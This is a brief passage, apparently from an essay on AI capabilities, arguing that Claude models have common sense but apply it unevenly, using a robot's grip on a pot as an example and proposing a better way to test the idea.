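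The current evidence best fits the view that the leading models have a great deal of common sense but apply it unevenly. The same Claude models made good decisions in writing and bad ones with a robot, and a single instruction fixed the grip on the pot. However, this view is hard to test, because any failure can be explained as knowledge that the model had but didn't use. In the pot test, the instruction itself supplied the missing fact, so the model may not have known it beforehand. A more general reminder, such as to think about how a person would lift the pot, would be a better test, because a model that then chose the handles must already have known about them.
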